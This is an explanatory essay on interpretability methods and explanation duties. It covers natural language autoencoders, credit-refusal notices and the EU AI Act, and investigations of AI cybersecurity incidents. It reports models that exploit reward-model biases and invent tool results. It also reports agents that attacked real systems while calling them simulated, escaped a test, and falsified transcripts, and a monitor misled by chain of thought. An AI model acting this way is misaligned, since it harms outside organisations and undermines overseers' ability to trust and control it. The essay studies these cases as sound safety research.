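Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the finished model to an automated investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The investigator succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models, not just that the model had odd habits. With an NLA, it could do this without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed that the recipe included chocolate, and found descriptions of "known reward model biases" in the activations. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into labelled features, revealed individual habits but not the idea that connected them.

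Despite this advantage, the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits the investigator found. When the investigator could search the documents from the first stage of training, it usually found the invented study almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs for a later layer described specific biases but not reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also revised the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, though they checked the revised scheme against their own marking of 22 reports.

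A subtler problem is that the verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the planted goal. The NLA's own training data didn't include the Oxford documents, but the original model had been trained on them. Given an activation about chocolate in a recipe, the verbaliser could have inferred the connection from its own knowledge of the study. Its output would still help someone find the hidden goal, but to claim that the goal was active in the model at that moment, they would have to rule out this possibility.

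*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids that problem. The researchers trained models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, then read their activations with verbalisers made for the original models, so the verbalisers had no prior information about the secrets. When three versions of the same model received identical text, the verbaliser gave a different answer for each, so the information must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found that a natural language autoencoder works almost as well on lightly retrained copies of its model. An investigator could use the same design to look for a goal, although a goal is much more complex than a secret word.

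Among models with planted behaviour, the Jacobian lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in one that appeased its reward model, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that wrote malicious code.

Bazzani and Mossing tested something closer to lying. They gave Qwen3 8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". On honest transcripts, the test had a false alarm rate of only about 1 percent. The descriptions evidently reflect something about the invention. But "mock" records are also common in software demonstrations, so the model may have treated the task as an exercise, without representing that it was misleading anyone. The results also varied greatly between training runs.

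### Behaviour that nobody planted

Success with planted behaviour may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of surprising responses from models and tested their causes by editing the prompts. In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to describe a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, whose code didn't match the names of its inputs. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

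They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Sometimes it saw only the transcript, and sometimes it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. Changing how often it could use them, or how many tokens it could examine, made no difference either.

The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But the NLA's output described that part of the prompt as causing the behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Reading a model's activations therefore doesn't automatically supply the explanation that critics say token attributions lack.

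Karvonen and colleagues think the planted cases are easier because the planted idea stands out. A secret word or a fictional study appears in the activations but not in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. In ordinary cases, the cause is usually in the prompt, among many other things the model is representing. Their experiment only let the tools read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the test itself, so the results aren't evidence against interventions like the rabbit and reward edits.

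### When is the word "goal" justified?

An investigator might say that the model with the planted objective has the goal of getting high scores from its reward model, while a sceptic might say that it just has 47 bad habits. Both descriptions predict that the model will put chocolate in recipes, so the investigator has to find cases where their predictions differ.

If an internal state represents the goal, it should predict behaviour across contexts. It should be active both when the model adds chocolate to a recipe and when it avoids recommending a doctor, even though these behaviours have nothing else in common. The five biases left out of the second stage of training are an especially useful test, because a goal of getting high scores from the reward model would give the model a reason to act on them too, and 47 separate habits would not.

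Changing the state should also change the behaviour in the way the goal predicts. Suppressing the state should weaken many of the habits at once and leave the model's cooking knowledge intact. A sharper test would change the model's representation of what its reward model rewards. If the model now represents chocolate as penalised, it should leave chocolate out if it has the goal, but keep adding it if it only has a habit. The experiment with odd and even numbers took this form in a much simpler setting. Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intention, the model should also no longer favour chocolate if it will get the full reward regardless.

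Finally, tests have to rule out rival descriptions. "The model recognises text like the Oxford study" and "the model is following an instruction" could both account for some of these results, so each needs a test that it could pass and the goal description could fail. Denamganaï recommends judging NLAs against equally specific rivals, because beating a description of an unrelated activation is too easy. Šekrst and Geld add that the test must be independent of the verbaliser's training, so that the verbaliser can't have learned to satisfy it. They would accept untested descriptions as leads in exploratory work, but would require an intervention before a description entered an audit record.

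These tests require predictions about what a model will do when its circumstances or its activations change. Investigators can check those predictions on any model whose activations they can read and alter. Šekrst and Geld doubt that investigators can verify hidden goals in models on the market, since nobody planted those goals and there is no answer to check against, but the tests don't require anyone to observe the goal itself.

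An investigator with only some of this evidence can make a weaker claim. In the faulty product case, a reliable reading of the activations might justify saying that the model represented the product as faulty while calling it safe. If changing that representation changed the answer, the investigator could add that the model had used the information. To say that the model meant to deceive the customer, they would also need evidence that it chose its words for their effect on the customer's beliefs.

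## What investigators, auditors and regulators have needed from explanations

A US lender that refuses someone credit must send them a notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The duty dates from Congress's 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it also covers refusals by machine-learning models. The rules specify what a notice must contain and what it can leave out, so they are a good starting point for examining what people need from explanations in practice.

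### Reasons for refusing credit

The official commentary on the rules, which Shanklin and colleagues analyse, requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't omit a factor that was a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why any factor counted against the applicant.

In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator confirmed that the duty to send accurate notices applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and in 2026 it dropped a rule under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its effects alone. The duty to send accurate notices is still in force.

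The notices have two purposes. One is to discourage lenders from discriminating, on the theory that people who must state their reasons are less likely to act on bad ones. The relevant intent here is the lender's. If a lender chose a harmless-looking factor because it correlates with race, the evidence is more likely to be in the lender's emails than in the model's activations. The other purpose is to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances next time.

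Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then gives each factor a Shapley value, with the profile of an approved applicant as the baseline. What it divides among the factors is the difference between the two applicants in the log-odds of default:

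$$s(z)=\ln\frac{f(z)}{1-f(z)}$$

Here f(z) is the model's estimate of the probability that an applicant with profile z will default, so s(z) is higher for riskier applicants. The notice lists the factors with the largest contributions. This is the same kind of explanation as a token attribution, applied to a form instead of a text.

Shanklin and colleagues ask which of the procedure's choices the legal setting justifies. The clearest case is the choice of reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just qualified. One of the commentary's example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrated it with a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of every input.

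Changing the applicant used for comparison can change the top reason for a credit decision. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the log-odds for each year less of credit history and 0.03 for each percentage point of available credit in use. An applicant has a 2-year history and uses 90 percent of their credit. Compared with someone who barely qualified, with 3 years and 50 percent, the history contributes 0.2 and the credit use 1.2. Compared with a very strong applicant, with 15 years and 30 percent, they contribute 2.6 and 1.8. The top reason changes from credit use to the short history, which the applicant can do little about, even though the model and the application are the same.

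The law gives less guidance on factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination, while late payments and recent credit inquiries raise them independently:

| Factor | Contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
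| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But improving either of the other two factors would help the applicant more, and if the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of improving each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If the model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, improving one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any weight in the ranking. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a reference near the approval standard but doesn't settle how to treat interactions. A lender could at least test a draft notice by improving the named factors, alone and together, and checking whether the model would then approve the application. That requires more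 runs of the model but no knowledge of its internals.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is less specific. Mahale quotes the text as amended in 2026, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures people need to interpret the system's outputs. Article 86(1) gives people subject to certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

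Suppose a company uses a language model to rank job applications, and a recruiter rejects everyone in the bottom half. The system's role in that procedure depends on what the recruiter did with the ranking, which no analysis of the model can establish. Scores for sentences in the application would be a reasonable start on explaining the main elements of the decision, and would be much more useful to a rejected applicant than a list of attention heads. If the scores pointed to a two-year gap in employment, the company could remove the gap from the application and see whether the ranking changed.

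"General logic" is ambiguous, but on an ordinary reading a provider could meet the duty by describing what the system takes in, what its developers trained it to do and how it turns scores into a recommendation. Token attributions for individual outputs don't describe a general logic, though a provider could summarise them over many cases. Mahale considers mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of this evidence, but argues that circuit evidence isn't yet reliable enough to file.

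The argument is based on the premise that an audit should lead two competent auditors to the same conclusion. Mahale's most lenient threshold for accepting a statement for filing was support from at least 80 percent of defensible analyses. The most common statement about GPT-2 small had support from 41 percent. Statements addressed to affected people, which were mainly about which part of the input mattered, had more support, but the simplest version still reached only 73 percent.

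Token attributions would have to pass the same test, and they might also fail it because they depend on the baseline. A regulator could reduce the disagreement by recommending a baseline, as the American commentary does with its examples. An equivalent recommendation for circuits is harder to identify, since fixing any one setting in the GPT-2 study left most pairs of analyses in disagreement.

### Did the model know the target was real?

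Some investigators need to know what a model represented as true. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic had reported three of the incidents in July, saying that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had written. If the models had made an honest mistake, the main remedy would be to isolate the test environment properly, but if they had ignored the evidence or didn't care, the fault was also in the models.

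The investigators read the chains of thought, interrupted copies of the transcripts to ask the model questions, and edited the transcripts before running the model again. They also read activations with natural language autoencoders and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Its chain of thought repeatedly called the internet a simulation. To find out whether the model could have recognized that the systems were real, Anthropic showed each tool result to separate copies of it, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had described 72 percent of the same results as part of the simulation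 and 1 percent as real.

Anthropic attributes the gap to biased reasoning, but part of the gap may have been reasonable. The separate copies hadn't read a prompt saying there was no internet access, and they were answering a direct question about whether the system was real. The experiment shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but not how far its instructions excused it for explaining that evidence away.

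Editing the transcript gave better evidence. The investigators went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package and added clearer signs that the network was real. The share of runs in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model still went ahead in about 45 percent of runs, as before. When they added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by that route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

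These results fit recklessness better than either an honest mistake or a wish to do harm. The model often acknowledged that the target might be real and continued anyway, but it mostly stopped when the evidence was conclusive. Its own recent actions also seem to have influenced it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90 percent of the time when given immediately before the action, but only 40 percent of the time when given three turns earlier.

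The model's answers to questions were less dependable. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13 percent otherwise. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed.

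Reading the activations added little certainty. The chain of thought explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of those the autoencoder's description indicated that it was real. In the template lens output, words of doubt such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences about a simulation and 8.2 percent in comparable text. Anthropic says these results are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest that the model had doubts it didn't express. It would help to know how often the autoencoder produces the same descriptions when the network really is simulated.

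A few descriptions of the model's answers also included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that this could describe only the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

### Authorisation, recognition and training

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target. Its chain of thought described the company's website as real, so investigators needed to explain why it went ahead, rather than look for a hidden belief about whether the site was real.

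Anthropic tested two explanations by replaying the attack with different additions to the transcript. With no additions, the model interacted with the company's system in about 69 percent of runs. Adding a domain record showing that the business was years old left the figure almost unchanged, at 67 percent. A banner stating that the system was off limits reduced it to 23 percent, and those interactions were mostly harmless browsing. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on signs that the attack was unauthorised, and hardly at all on further evidence that the target was real.

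This is a good explanation in terms of something like a belief, and it came entirely from changes to the text. A token attribution for the first attack might have correctly highlighted the company's name, but it wouldn't have distinguished "this company is real" from "this company is part of the exercise".

The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When the investigators reran it from that point, it backed off within ten steps in 5.5 percent of runs, and in none when they replaced the name with a fictitious one. When they inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the target was real, it backed off every time, compared with 14 percent of runs for a neutral sentence. Recognising a real target clearly could stop the model, but a reader of the original transcript would have greatly overestimated how reliably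 it did so.

Anthropic trusts the chains of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. That reason is odd, because experience with a method doesn't make it faithful, and the claim that Anthropic withdrew had come from reading chains of thought. The edited transcripts seem stronger, because they put the proposed explanations through a test that one of them failed. Their weaknesses include imperfect simulations of the tools' responses and earlier misbehaviour that remained in the transcript. Anthropic also reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

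Taking the model's account at face value also caused a practical problem. When the investigators later tested one of Anthropic's monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions with the chain of thought included. It flagged about 50 percent when they removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results.

Anthropic also wanted to know how training had led the model to reason this way. No explanation of a single output could answer that, whether it described tokens, circuits or goals. Anthropic therefore trained two versions from the same starting point, one with additional tasks that taught the model to respect boundaries and accept failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, that version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. The released model's lack of these tasks probably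 contributed to its biased reasoning, but the investigators found no single root cause.

### Incidents with less evidence about the model's reasoning

In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models did better. The cause could be better training or a greater awareness of being tested.

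Investigators can't settle that dispute by counting harmful actions. In Anthropic's own simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Recognising a test might lead one model to behave well because it is being examined and another to behave badly because nothing seems to be at stake. An investigator therefore has to establish whether a model recognised the test and, if so, how that affected its actions.

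Another incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They could not examine or run the main model involved, and METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability.

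Those transcripts were imperfect evidence, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the ones it evaluated. Henry argues that the model looked unreadable because nobody had tried to read it. His complaint about access seems fair, but reading the activations might not have settled much, because the same kind of evidence was weak in Anthropic's investigation. The larger loss may have been the chance to edit the transcripts and rerun the model.

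### Two laboratories change their priorities

The groups that have worked most on describing models' internals have become less committed to describing them completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress by experiment. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, described the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, where the first example was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests.

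Part of the reason was that the existing tools weren't good enough. The team wrote, in a post Henry quotes, that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The published circuits for picking a name or completing a fact describe much simpler behaviour than that of Mythos 5, which worked for a day and took nearly two thousand actions.

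Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. The team now focuses on work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misbehaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

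Lindsey says investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its context drove the decision. Token attributions answer something close to the second question. Both laboratories now look for partial accounts of a model's internals that answer a particular question, though neither has decided that token scores are enough. Their approach is good evidence about what safety teams find useful, but weaker evidence about what a complete explanation would contain, since a team may drop a goal because it is too difficult.

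Nick Cammarata, who worked on the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1, was more optimistic in an October 2026 essay, arguing that neural networks are more legible than people believe. Sceptics can point to the many prompts for which attribution graphs gave little insight, but an optimist could reply that this reflects the tools of 2025 rather than a limit on what is possible. A demonstration on a long agent transcript would be more persuasive than either argument. Even with a complete description of the model's steps, investigators would still have to decide which of them, if any, amounted to believing that a target was real.

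### Choosing an explanation for a purpose

A more detailed explanation isn't always more useful. Developers can fix many faults by finding the responsible part of the input, changing it and running the model again. A rule that has succeeded on new cases is more useful for predicting behaviour than an untested account of the model's internals. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested, for example, could read activations but didn't improve predictions.

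| Purpose | Least detailed explanation that serves it | Test it should pass | When it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | The main factors, compared with a stated standard for approval | Changing the named factors changes the decision as the explanation implies | Factors act together, or the dispute is about what the organisation intended |
| Debugging | A score for each passage or token, to locate the likely cause | Changing that part of the input removes the fault | The fault persists when the input changes, or its source is in the training |
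| Predicting behaviour | A rule that links situations to outputs | The rule predicts new cases, including some that the model gets wrong | The new situations differ greatly from those tested, so the model's internal steps may matter |
| Judging intent | An account of what the model represented as true and what the action was meant to achieve | Changing the evidence, the permission or the expected result changes the action as the account predicts | Several accounts predict the same behaviour, so investigators also need to intervene on the activations |
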